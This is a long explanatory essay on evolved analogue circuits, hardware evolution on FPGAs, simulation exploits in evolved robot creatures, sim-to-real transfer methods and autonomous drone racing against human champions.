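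Neither Koza's 2010 survey nor the amplifier paper describes building and measuring any of the group's circuits. For the ST5 antenna, a bench test could expose an error in the simulator before launch. Without an equivalent test, the evidence for the evolved circuits is that they worked in SPICE under the conditions the group chose. The patents can't substitute for such a test, because they cover the human inventors' circuits, and most of the evolved circuits were different.

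### Why industry did not adopt it

McConaghy and Gielen had experience bringing design tools into industry. In their 2005 paper *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD*, they estimated that evolving a reasonably complex circuit with proper allowance for robustness would take 150 years on a cluster of 1,000 one-gigahertz computers.

At Koza's rate of doubling, that would fall to less than two months within 15 years. But McConaghy and Gielen argued that faster computers would not solve the problem, which they called "Anti-Mooreware". The progress that makes processors faster also shrinks the transistors in the circuits engineers want to design. Smaller transistors vary more from one to the next, so each candidate needs more testing. I find this the most convincing objection to Koza's forecast, because it holds even if his figures for computing power are right.

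Some later work restricted the search. McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2011), in *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies*, describe MOJITO, a system that combines building blocks specified and trusted by experts. Its circuits are "trustworthy by construction", but the search can find only combinations of those blocks. Koza's group had given its search almost no knowledge of circuits in order to show how much it could do alone, but that lack of knowledge was a handicap for working engineers.

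Genetic programming had better prospects in circuit modelling, where it finds a formula that predicts how an existing circuit will behave. McConaghy and Gielen judged this use ready for industry and found that it outperformed nine other modelling methods across six problems. An inaccurate formula is easier to catch than a fragile circuit, since an engineer can check the formula against more simulations.

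Koza seems to publish less on the subject now. The newest journal article in the Genetic Programming Bibliography's *Entries for John Koza* is the 2010 survey that contains his forecast.

Designers of commercial analogue circuits still mostly adapt topologies they know. Much of the current research on generating new topologies uses models trained on existing circuits. *AnalogToBi* (2026) describes a model that generates circuits of a requested type. In a test with 1,000 samples per type, 95.6% of the circuits matched the request. A match means that a circuit looks like the requested type, such as an amplifier, but not that it performs well. The system is currently designed to produce electrically valid circuits, and the paper includes SPICE tests only as case studies.

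*EXPLORE* (2026) combines a language model with a tree search that uses simulator feedback to decide which partial circuits to extend. *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (2026) still uses evolution, but combines it with language models. None of this work is evidence that evolved or learned topologies have become normal in commercial design.

### One method, many separate searches

Koza's record is strong evidence that genetic programming is a general method. His group deliberately kept its technique uniform across the six recent patents, and much the same approach produced controllers and telescope eyepieces. Koza lists conditions that suit the method, including a clear objective, a good simulator and a tolerance for approximate answers. These conditions are common in engineering but far from universal.

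Some of the results were general in a limited way. The group evolved "parameterized topologies", in which formulas set the component values, so one result can solve a family of related problems. The patented controllers were also meant for a range of industrial processes. But in each case, people had chosen the family in advance and built it into the evaluator.

The record provides little evidence about generality of agent. Producing a good filter in one run did not make the next run better at designing amplifiers, because each run started from random programs. The researchers carried the lessons from one run to the next. A trained model can retain some of those lessons itself, and *EXPLORE* reuses its search to collect training data, so circuits found in one search can improve the model that guides later ones. This differs from Koza's method, but the skill that accumulates is in designing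 analogue circuits.

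## Circuits evolved on physical hardware

Koza's circuits existed only in the simulator that scored them. In the mid-1990s, a group at the University of Sussex instead built each candidate circuit and measured it. This was practical because of the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that an engineer can rewire almost instantly by writing new bits into its memory. Researchers call a search that tests physical circuits "intrinsic" and one that relies on a simulator "extrinsic".

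Besides avoiding simulator errors, the Sussex group wanted evolution to make use of a chip's physics. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) argued in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that engineers impose many of their rules to keep circuits simple enough to analyse. For example, they divide a circuit into modules that interact as little as possible and synchronise its parts with a clock. A search that only measures behaviour needs neither rule. The group also considered it infeasible to simulate the detailed physics of semiconductors, so the search had to run on a real chip.

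### Telling two tones apart without a clock

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the best-known test of this idea in detail. He used a 10 by 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, a chip with 4,096 cells in a square grid. Each cell can apply a simple logical function to signals from its four neighbours, and can also pass a signal straight across. Setting one cell takes 18 bits, so each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits.

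There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ such strings, or about 10⁵⁴². None of them can damage the chip, because its internal connections run in only one direction. The program could therefore load any string without checking it first.

The circuit's input was a square wave, which switches abruptly between a low and a high voltage, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Its single output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. This is very easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor outside the chip to act as a timer, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit had to tell the frequencies apart using cells that each respond in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the slower wave takes a millisecond to repeat, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task would be impossible.

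The search used a fairly ordinary genetic algorithm with a population of 50 bit strings. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the program bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. Crossover had a probability of 0.7, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

To score a candidate, the program reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order. This took five seconds. Over 5,000 generations, the measurements alone would take about two weeks, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. Thompson worked on another project while it ran.

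### A score that rewards small improvements

A circuit called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The fitness function compared the totals for the two tones:

F ∝ |k₁ Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz)|

Each i is the integrator's reading for one burst, and each sum covers the five bursts of one tone. F therefore measures the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. It is highest when the output stays at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 for the other. Because F uses the absolute difference, either tone can have the high output. The best circuit switched which tone had the high output partway through the run.

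The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but the difference was essential. If a circuit connects its input straight to its output, the output is high half the time for both tones, so the circuit should score zero. In practice, the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so with equal constants these useless circuits scored a little above zero and the search got stuck on them. Thompson adjusted the constants to cancel the effect.

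Earlier experiments failed because they used a simpler score, based only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and a logical 1. The search needed a path of very small improvements, and this score missed most of them. At generation 220 of the successful run, for example, the best circuit mostly copied its input, but with a fast ripple that slightly lowered the voltage of the high half of the wave. A change like this affects the average voltage but may never move the output across the threshold. By generation 1,100, the output stayed at almost exactly 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz wave. The average voltages for the two tones, about 5 and 2.5 volts, earned the circuit roughly half the maximum score.

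An evolutionary search can succeed even when its score depends on a threshold. *Evolution in Materio* describes a later search that used a physical material instead of a chip to find a circuit that could tell a 100 Hz tone from a 5 kHz tone. The score was the percentage of output samples on the correct side of a 0.1-volt threshold. Some attempts succeeded and others did not. This score gives partial credit to a circuit that is right some of the time, which may be why the threshold was less of an obstacle.

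In Thompson's run, the outputs at first became stranger, and he writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. Logic gates are amplifiers that engineers normally keep at one extreme or the other so that they can treat the voltages as ones and zeros, but the score did not require this. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes had disappeared. Thompson saw no further change in roughly another thousand generations.

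### Thirty-two cells, some of them unconnected

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every wiring route to the output. About half the cells had no such route, so in theory they could not affect the output.

Thompson then tested the cells by clamping them, or holding their outputs at a constant 0 or 1. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and ran a longer version of the fitness test. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell. Some cells in the top-left corner had effects too small for the test to detect when clamped one at a time, but clamping all of them together caused noticeable errors. For these, he watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes.

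This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, some of which had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of those in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping another, at the bottom right, severely damaged performance even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he had not established which.

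Thompson and his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell later spent months studying the circuit. They called it "bizarre", and Gordon and Bentley note in *On Evolvable Hardware* that some of its mechanisms remained unexplained. While the input was high, the circuit's feedback loops settled into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output was correct for the length of time the input had been high, so something on the chip was keeping track of time while the circuit appeared inactive.

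The best guess was that the circuit's behaviour depended on a stray capacitance that slowly charged or discharged. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. The unconnected cells lay beside or on signal paths where tiny delays mattered, which explains how they could affect the output.

Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, but he conceded that "genius designers" could always prove him wrong. He did not compare it with a human design made under the same restrictions, so the result, though remarkable, doesn't meet the standard for "superhuman". Engineers also have little reason to try to beat it under those restrictions, since they can add a clock.

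### How much the circuit depended on its surroundings

The temperature of the chip's case was about 31 °C during the search, give or take 5 degrees. The finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. At 31.2 °C it also had a good margin for error, with a steady output of 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kHz.

The circuit kept time only through the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature, so heating or cooling the chip moved the boundary between the two outputs. Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. He cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, and the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. In both cases the output was wrong only a small fraction of the time. Layzell (1998),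 in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, still considered the working range small by conventional standards.

Thompson next loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original region, the best circuit again got worse, but another worked perfectly. The population kept enough variety to adapt quickly, even though no single circuit worked equally well in both regions.

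Popular accounts often make the circuit sound more fragile than it was. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes it as working "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab". It also presents electromagnetic coupling as fact, whereas Thompson offered it as one possibility. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* counts 37 working gates instead of 32. It also says that disabling any one of five disconnected cells stopped the chip from telling the tones apart, but Thompson found that some of these cells had only minor effects.

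The popular claim that the circuit depended on one particular chip has better support. Thompson predicted this problem in his original paper but only tested moving the circuit within the same chip. Gordon and Bentley report that it also did not transfer well to a different chip.

### Scoring on several chips at once

As a remedy, Thompson proposed varying the test conditions. He planned to use about ten chips of the same model from different manufacturing batches, hold them at different temperatures and vary their supply voltages. Each candidate circuit would run on all the chips, and its score would depend on its performance under every condition. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. Robotics researchers do something similar when they randomize a simulator's settings during training.

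Thompson later tried this with five chips, as Gordon and Bentley describe. He kept them at the limits of conditions including temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences, packaging and output load. The search started from the final population of the original experiment. Some robustness evolved in four of five cases. This is encouraging, but it could not guarantee that a circuit would work under every combination of conditions within those limits.

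In a related experiment, Thompson and Layzell again scored circuits under varied conditions, but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuits could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a digital simulator reproduced its behaviour exactly, so it did not depend on unexplained features of the chip. The search had found a circuit with the robustness of an ordinary digital design, although no rule required the design to be digital. Because the experiment combined the clock with the varied conditions, it does not show how much each contributed.

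NASA researchers explored a different way to deal with temperature. Space electronics may have to work below −220 °C or above 470 °C, according to Tech Briefs, so a single circuit might not cover the whole range. *EHW Approach to Temperature Compensation of Electronics* proposes evolving several circuits, each suited to part of the range. The evolved circuits can then stay specialized, but somebody still has to make sure the right one is in use at each temperature.

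### A search for an oscillator that found a radio

Layzell built his own test board because engineers could not probe the inside of an FPGA. The board, which he called the Evolvable Motherboard, used programmable switches to connect parts such as transistors in almost any arrangement. In one set of experiments, he tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. It was meant to run at 25 kHz using ten transistors and no capacitors.

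Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a paper from 2002, give the score as:

F = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output signal, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds. The constant k sets how much frequency counts compared with strength. A steady 20 kHz signal would get 80% of the full reward for frequency. A signal with the same average that varied between 16 and 24 kHz would get two-thirds as much.

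The first term rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise, to get the search started. Layzell added it because a random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate, as preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation had confirmed. He gave no frequency reward at or below 60 Hz, so that a circuit could not earn it by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply. He did not anticipate the other outside signals in the room.

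Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, which came within 1% of the target frequency. An oscilloscope showed that some other high-scoring circuits produced signals of only 10 to 50 millivolts, with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which in effect made them radio receivers. The waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn the circuits a good score.

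They supported this explanation by showing how the circuits could receive a signal. A receiver for such weak waves needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms provided the input. In many of the circuits, the output voltage also rose and stayed high when a person's hand came close, and it fell if the person was connected to earth. This confirmed that the input was extremely sensitive.

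The evidence for the radio's source is less direct, because the paper does not describe switching off the computers or shielding the circuit to see if the signal disappeared. Radio pickup is still a convincing explanation because it accounts for both the unstable frequency and the sensitivity to a hand.

Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) calls the result cheating and quotes Layzell's reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor". The circuit is an exploit, but the score could not distinguish a signal the circuit generated from one it received, and it rewarded amplified noise by design.

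The real oscillators also depended on odd physical details. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after Layzell reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if he set the switches in their original order. He suspected that this order left a particular electrical charge in the circuit. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure them was plugged in, because current flowed to earth through it.

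### Why a simulation would probably have missed it

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a new kind of sensor in simulation, because the programmer has to decide in advance which environmental influences can affect each component and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to keep the computation manageable. A normal simulation of ten transistors would not include radio waves from a computer across the room, or treat the tracks on a circuit board as an aerial. Layzell simulated one of the oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected the real circuit to have, but the simulated circuit failed to oscillate.

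Jon Bird and Paul Layzell name three conditions for a device to develop a sensor that its designer did not specify. The device must be in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed roles, and those parts must respond to many kinds of influence. They know of only one earlier device that did this, which the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask passed electric current through a dish of iron salt solution, in which metal threads grew and dissolved. He trained the system in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one by increasing the current when it behaved as he wanted.

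One objection is that a programmer who thought of radio waves could add them to a simulation. Bird and Layzell answer that the programmer, not the search, would then have identified the useful signal. This is fair, but it limits their claim. A search in simulation can't find an influence that the model leaves out, but it can still find uses for the modelled physics that nobody anticipated.

### What physical testing does and doesn't solve

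Evaluating circuits on real hardware removes simulator error, because each score is based on voltages the circuit actually produced. Gordon and Bentley report that Koza's group could not build many of its simulated circuits, partly because the simulator allowed unrealistically high currents. An intrinsic search, which tests each candidate on hardware, would have rejected those circuits immediately.

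But a physical test covers only the conditions in which it takes place. Thompson tested his circuits on one region of one chip within a 10-degree range, and Layzell tested his in a room full of computers and test equipment. The searches had no information about which of these conditions would be present elsewhere. An evolved circuit can fail because a simulator left out something that matters, or because the circuit relied on something in the laboratory that is missing where people use it.

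Adrian Stoica and colleagues found that some transistor networks evolved on hardware did not work in simulation, so they tested some candidates in each generation on hardware and others in software. They called this "mixtrinsic" evolution. A design that depends on a quirk of one environment is likely to be eliminated when its descendants are tested in the other. But the method also selects against designs that use real physical effects the simulator leaves out, and exploiting those effects was the original attraction of evolving circuits on hardware.

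### Why the field shrank, and attempts to revive it

Thompson's method depended on knowing what each bit in the chip's configuration file did. Xilinx published this information for the XC6200 series, which made the chips unusually suitable for research, but it discontinued the series soon after his experiments. Manufacturers then stopped documenting their file formats and began encrypting the files, for cost and security reasons. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, argue that this halted the research for nearly two decades.

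Whitley and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers attribute the decline to slow evaluations and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Both explanations are plausible. Losing the chip made the experiments very hard to continue, but keeping it would not have solved the problem of mass production. Manufacturers need a design that works on every copy of a chip, and Whitley and colleagues say this is why most evolutionary circuit design now relies on simulation.

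The revival began with Project IceStorm, whose developers worked out the file format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, and presented it in 2015. Whitley and colleagues used the chip to evolve an oscillator from 96 logic blocks. They first restricted the connections and functions the search could use, because the full configuration had 864 bits per block. Loading each candidate took about 3.5 seconds, which made even simple experiments slow.

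The oscillator reached its target frequency, but its frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz. It produced no output on two other chips of the same model, and on another it ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. After they refrigerated the chip at 7 °C, the circuit did not work until the chip had warmed up for several minutes.

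The chips differed slightly before any evolution took place. The same group loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four chips, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. A difference of about 6% is harmless in most digital circuits, where a clock controls the timing, but it can ruin a circuit that uses the chip's own delays to keep time.

Whitley and colleagues released their software and instructions, and the open-source project BitstreamEvolution runs on an iCE40 and an inexpensive Arduino microcontroller. In 2022, another group evolved a tone discriminator on an iCE40. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports that the group's system could reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as often as previous approaches. This removes much of the delay between tests, though each candidate still has to run long enough for the program to measure its response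 to the tones.

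## Robot controllers trained in simulation

Most searches for robot controllers run in a physics simulator because a real robot that tries thousands of bad ways to walk will break, and it can't try them faster than real time. Adrian Thompson didn't face the risk of damage, since he could safely load any string of bits onto his chip. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once. The resulting controllers depend on how the simulator models friction, impacts and motors, and the search can exploit any of its mistakes.

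### Falling, twitching and vibrating creatures

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes many first-hand accounts of such mistakes. One comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and the small neural networks that moved their joints. To evolve walking, Sims scored each creature by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. When a 10-metre tower falls flat, its centre moves about 5 metres sideways, so it scores half a metre per second without moving any joints. The physics was correct, but the score also rewarded the energy stored in the starting position. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

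Peter Krcah had a similar problem when scoring simulated creatures on jumping. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, which sometimes favoured towers that stood still. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures improved nearly tenfold on this score, but their movements showed that they weren't jumping. They were long poles with a heavy "head", which toppled head first and swung their feet into the air.

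Other exploits used errors in the simulated physics. Sims's first simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats the speed as constant during each one:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v(t) Δt

When Euler's method simulates a mass bouncing on a spring, it multiplies the system's energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where ω measures how rapidly the mass oscillates and Δt is the time step. The true energy stays the same. The error is 0.01% per step when ωΔt is 0.01, but 1% when ωΔt is 0.1, which doubles the energy in about 70 steps. Fast movements therefore gain far more energy than slow ones. Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at impossible speeds.

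Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The search produced bodies with only a few cells, and the lowest cells could sink into the ground during a long step before the program registered a collision. The program then pushed them out with a corrective force. If that force is proportional to depth, a cell that sinks ten times as deep receives a hundred times as much energy. This spurious energy made the robots vibrate and slide across the floor until the researchers increased the damping, raised the minimum body size and changed how the program chose its time steps.

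In 1997, Robert Feldt searched for software that could bring aircraft to a stop as they landed on a carrier, by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to the arresting cable. Programs scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. The programs were producing forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress.

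These stories show that exploits arise in unrelated simulators written by competent people, and that a high score alone may not reveal them. They can't show how often exploits occur, because the organizers asked researchers for anecdotes and chose 32 of the 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the searches that ran without incident.

Some surprises in the collection were valid solutions. Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for fast gaits for a six-legged robot, covering every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They expected to find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but the search found one in which the simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. When a real robot was damaged, it could start from the stored gaits and, in under two minutes, find one that still worked.

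### Noise, randomization and correction

Fixing each exploit after it appears is slow, and a subtler one may go unnoticed until somebody builds the robot. Researchers have developed several ways to make controllers rely less on a simulator's errors.

In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey, who worked at Sussex as Thompson did, tested the simplest way to help controllers transfer from simulation to a real robot. They added random errors to the simulated sensors and motors of a small wheeled robot. Controllers transferred best when the noise was about as large as in the real robot. With too little noise, a controller could rely on precision that the real robot didn't have, and with too much, it could come to depend on the noise itself.

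Jakobi then proposed "minimal simulations", which model only the few features of the world that a task requires. Everything else varies so widely between trials that a controller gains nothing by relying on it. A simulation of a robot in a corridor might model how the robot's sensors respond to the walls, but randomize what happens when it scrapes along one. A controller that scores well will tend to avoid scraping the walls, so the simulation doesn't need to model scraping accurately.

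Domain randomization applies much the same idea to detailed simulators, as Thompson planned to do with physical chips. At the start of each trial, the program draws values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor delay, which together form a set ξ. The search then looks for the controller π with the best average score over all the sets it might draw:

maximize E[J(π, ξ)]

Suppose a simulated gripper can hold a block with a light squeeze when the friction coefficient is 0.8. If the real coefficient is 0.6, the block slips. A gripper trained on random values from 0.4 to 1.2 has to squeeze harder, which works on the real block but uses more force than a rougher one needs. Randomization often has this drawback, because a controller that must work in many versions of the world may not be the best one for the real version. It also can't correct an error that every version shares. If the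 simulator treats all objects as rigid, varying their mass won't prepare a gripper to hold a sponge.

Engineers can also fit the simulator to measurements. They record a robot's movements, play the same commands into the simulator and compare the two paths. Aljalbout and colleagues give a standard measure of the difference:

E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim(t) − s_real(t)‖²

Here s(t) is the state of the robot at time t, such as the positions and speeds of its joints, and T is the number of moments compared. The engineers adjust friction, delays and other parameters to reduce E. But the closest fit to the data doesn't always produce the best controller. In some work that Aljalbout and colleagues review, choosing parameters for control performance gave better results than using the most likely physical values.

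Fitting fails when the simulator's equations have the wrong form, because no value of friction will make a rigid model bend. A residual model can help. The simulator makes its prediction as usual, and a second model, trained on real data, adds a correction:

next state = simulator(s, a) + correction(s, a)

where a is the robot's action. Researchers have used such corrections for air forces on fast drones, flexible joints and soft robot arms. The correction is reliable only in situations similar to those in the recordings, so engineers need data from the kind of movement they want.

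### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI tested the limits of randomization. One humanlike hand had to turn the cube and rotate its faces without dropping it. The fingers constantly make and break contact with the cube, and simulators model contact poorly.

The researchers trained the controller entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and a program adjusts the network to earn more reward. Training began in a nearly fixed environment. Whenever the controller became successful, the program made the task harder by widening the ranges from which the simulation drew its random parameters, so the researchers did not have to guess the right range for each one.

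On the real hand, the controller solved the cube in 60% of attempts from scrambles that took 15 face turns to undo, and in 20% from the hardest scrambles, which took 26. These rates are rough because each comes from only ten attempts. The cube used in these attempts had built-in sensors that measured the positions of its faces. With cameras alone, the rates fell to 20% and zero.

A conventional algorithm worked out the sequence of turns that would solve the puzzle, and the network controlled the fingers that made them. The hand was remarkably dexterous for a robot in 2019, but it was far less reliable than a person's, so it doesn't qualify as superhuman.

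### How fifty seconds of flight corrected a simulator

Drone racing allows a better comparison with people. Pilots wearing video headsets steer small four-propeller drones through a series of gates, and performance is measured by time. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions using only its onboard sensors and computer. The races were held in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*.

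Swift had two main parts. A perception system used a camera and motion sensors to estimate the drone's position, speed and orientation. A small neural network then converted those estimates into commands for thrust and rotation. During training, the network received a reward at each moment t:

r = r_progress + r_view + r_smooth − r_crash

r_progress = λ × (d(t−1) − d(t))

Here d is the distance to the next gate and λ is a constant, so the drone received more reward for approaching the gate faster. The second term rewarded it for keeping the gate in view, because seeing the gate improved its position estimate. The third rewarded smooth commands. A crash subtracted 5 points and ended the trial.

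The simulator was already detailed. Kaufmann and colleagues had fitted its air forces to flights on the same track, and they modelled the battery as well. They still found that a controller trained only in simulation performed poorly on the real drone, so they added a correction in four steps:

1. They trained a controller in simulation for 100 million time steps. At 100 commands a second, this is more than 11 days of flying, but it took 50 minutes on one workstation.
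2. They flew that controller on the real track while a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras, recorded the drone's exact position. Three flights gave about 50 seconds of data.
3. They compared the recordings with the simulator's predictions and the drone's own position estimates, and built a model of each kind of error.
4. They added both models to the simulator and trained the controller for another 20 million steps.

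The drone's position estimates drifted differently on each flight, so the team used a statistical model that generates many plausible drifts. The errors in the simulated forces were largely repeatable, so the program found the five most similar moments in the flight data and averaged their errors.

The team tested how much the correction mattered by comparing Swift in simulation with three other systems: a controller trained in an idealized simulator, one trained with domain randomization, and a conventional system that followed a precomputed fastest path. With ideal physics and perfect position estimates, all four completed the track, and the conventional system was fastest. With more realistic physics or noisy estimates, none of the other three completed a lap. They improved when given the same model of position errors as Swift, but only Swift finished reliably. Repeating the correction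 with new flight data changed Swift's lap time by 0.02 seconds.

### Swift against three champions

The human pilots had a week to practise on the track, which had seven gates and a 75-metre lap. Their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and propulsion. Each race lasted three laps.

| Pilot | Races | Won by Swift | Pilot's best race time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 17.956 s |
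| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 18.746 s |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 21.160 s |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, 17.465 seconds. The wins alone are modest evidence that it was the better racer, since a racer with an even chance in each race would win at least 15 of 25 about one time in five. The lap times are more convincing because, over hundreds of laps, Swift was faster on average and more consistent, although the human pilots did not always fly as fast as they could.

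Some of Swift's advantage came from its hardware. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. But its camera took 30 images a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120. Swift also flew tighter turns, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it planned further ahead than people do.

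Swift was superhuman in speed on this track, but it was less robust than the pilots. Four of its ten losses followed a collision with the other drone, and another four followed a collision with a gate. A human pilot could crash at full speed and keep racing if the drone still worked, but Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash. It also had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. A change in the lighting could make its perception system fail.

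Guido de Croon of Delft University of Technology wrote a commentary for the journal that published the result. According to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, he wrote that a drone that could win anywhere would also have to handle wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other racers.

### Winning on an unfamiliar track

In April 2025, de Croon's group entered a competition in Abu Dhabi whose organizers supplied the drones, designed the track and banned motion capture. Each drone had a single forward-facing camera. The group's system won both the time trial for autonomous drones and a knockout tournament against human pilots, as Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe in *MonoRace*. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls the tournament win the first time an autonomous drone had beaten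 a human pilot in an international racing competition.

Without motion capture, the team could not measure errors as Swift's developers had, so it relied on wide randomization. For most of its networks, the training program varied nearly every physical parameter by 30% to 50% around its estimated value. The control network had only three layers of 64 artificial neurons and sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second.

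The group trained six networks that balanced speed and safety differently. The most cautious finished the two-lap course in about 23 seconds and completed 38 of 43 flights. The fastest took about 16 seconds. It was trained with less randomization in several parameters, but its rewards also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomization on speed. On its fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the simulator's values by more than 30%, but the drone remained stable.

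The team also used the race gates to correct its camera settings, because every crash or repair could shift the flexible camera mount by a degree or two. After a flight, a program calculated where each gate should have appeared in the images and adjusted the camera angles until the calculated and actual gates overlapped as much as possible. The known size of the gates thus partly replaced the motion capture used for Swift.

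In simulation, the networks completed about 90% of their flights. Their real finishing times closely matched the simulated averages, but simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not properly model errors in the drone's position estimates. One network crashed in two of its first four flights when violent turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, a problem the network could not have learned to handle from its simulator. The engineers changed the software to substitute a predicted acceleration whenever the accelerometer passed its limit, and the next three flights succeeded.

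Aljalbout and colleagues describe a useful check for such cases. Engineers test several controllers both in simulation and in the real world, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation near 1 means that an improvement in simulation is likely to carry over to the real world. For the Abu Dhabi drone, the correlation would depend on what was scored, because simulation predicted lap times well but not crash rates.

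In the knockout tournament, the drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59. The official results give no finishing time for its human opponent in either race. They give no time for the drone or the pilot in the final, so the drone's win there was not decided by comparing two completed runs. The fastest human time in the published results is 19.14 seconds, from a race between two pilots who had already lost. Bahnam and colleagues therefore have strong evidence that their drone was faster than the human pilots, but the tournament had too few races to measure how often it would win.

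Their success also did not extend to autonomous racing in general. Two other autonomous entries lost to human pilots in the quarter-finals. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), which describes another team's entry, reports a top speed of 43.2 km/h in its time trial, while the winning drone reached just over 100 km/h. In a separate race among four autonomous drones, the Delft drone could not detect other aircraft, so it hit a slower one while trying to overtake it and finished third.

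### A human win in 2026

The competition returned to Abu Dhabi in January 2026. Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, reports that a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds. The Delft group came second with 12.832 seconds.

The institute's drone then raced MinChan Kim, a world champion from South Korea, in a best-of-nine final. Each had won four races before the last one, according to the news site DroneDJ. Kim was ahead when the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes a pilot waiting for the machine to make a mistake.

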